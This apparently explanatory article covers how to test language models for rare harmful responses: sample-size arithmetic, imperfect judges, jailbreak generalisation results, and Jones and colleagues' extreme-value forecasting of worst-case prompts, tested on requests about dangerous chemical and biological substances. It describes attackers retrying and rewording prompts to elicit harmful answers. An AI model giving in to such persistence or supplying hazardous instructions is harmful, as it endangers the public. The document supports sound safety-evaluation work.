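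A weaker claim takes much less testing to check. Suppose a developer wants to show that no more than 5% of prompts have a failure rate above 0.1%. If more did, over 0.005% of all responses would be unsafe, since 5% of 0.1% is 0.005%. The developer can rule this out with 95% confidence by sampling one response to each of about 60,000 randomly chosen prompts and finding that all of them are safe. But up to 5% of prompts could still have any failure rate.

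These calculations assume a perfect judge. If the judge misses half of all harmful responses, 2,995 clean verdicts show only that the failure rate is below 0.2%. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, humans will have to check about 30 false alarms in every 3,000 responses. At failure rates this low, the judge can easily make more errors than the model.

### Prompts that nobody tested

Testing 1,000 prompts can't establish with certainty how a model will respond to another prompt, even if the test collects 9.9 million responses. A per-prompt safety limit doesn't depend on the mix of prompts, but training can enforce it only on the prompts it uses.

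Testing a model only on prompts from its training dataset can miss most of the increase in harmful responses. In Niu and colleagues' experiments, Safe RLHF raised the Qwen model's rate of harmful responses from 3.0% to 3.9% on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of the training data, but from 3% to 25% on JailbreakBench.

Methods can also differ greatly in how well they generalise to hostile prompts. Pandit and colleagues tested a CS-RLHF model and a Safe RLHF model on 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests as harmless ones. The CS-RLHF cost model rated 106 of the CS-RLHF model's responses safe, compared with 22 of the Safe RLHF model's.

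People who want harmful answers choose their prompts deliberately, and they can try again after a refusal. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. They can also reword the request until they find a prompt that works more often. For these users, the model's failure rate on its worst prompts matters more than its average failure rate.

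### Forecasting rare failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how bad the worst prompts will be in a set too large for a developer to test. For each test prompt, they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows a particular harmful behaviour. This probability is useful even if every sampled response is safe, because it distinguishes a prompt that fails once in a million attempts from one that fails once in a thousand.

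Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. It is roughly the highest probability a developer should expect among n prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts this pattern for a wide class of distributions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. On this line, −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

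For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the most dangerous 1% have elicitation probabilities above one in a million, and the most dangerous 0.1% have probabilities above one in 10,000. The value of −ln Q has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the forecasts are:

| Number of prompts | −ln Q | Highest expected elicitation probability |
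|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

Even if a model met a 5% chance constraint on all 1,000 test prompts, and its highest violation probability on any of them was 1/500 of the limit, it would still be likely to break the constraint on at least one of a million prompts.

The forecasts also give the total risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful response when the model answers each of n prompts once:

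1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one failure across many prompts can be high even if no prompt is dangerous by itself. If 100,000 prompts each fail on average once in 100,000 attempts, trying each one once gives about a 63% chance of at least one failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. To avoid sampling a huge number of responses, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model.

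One study used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. As with average costs, the behaviour of typical prompts was a poor guide to the worst ones.

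The probability of one specific answer understates the risk, since a model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether each response contained a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability of a response containing the term would exceed one half.

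These results are encouraging, but the method depends on ten scores from one test set, so an unlucky sample can distort a forecast. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas forecasting for a billion prompts from a test set of 1,000 would require a factor of a million.

The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's answers. Automated searches for prompts that make the model fail can imitate such attackers. But a search can find prompts too unusual for any user to send, and it can miss real weaknesses if it explores the wrong kinds of prompt.
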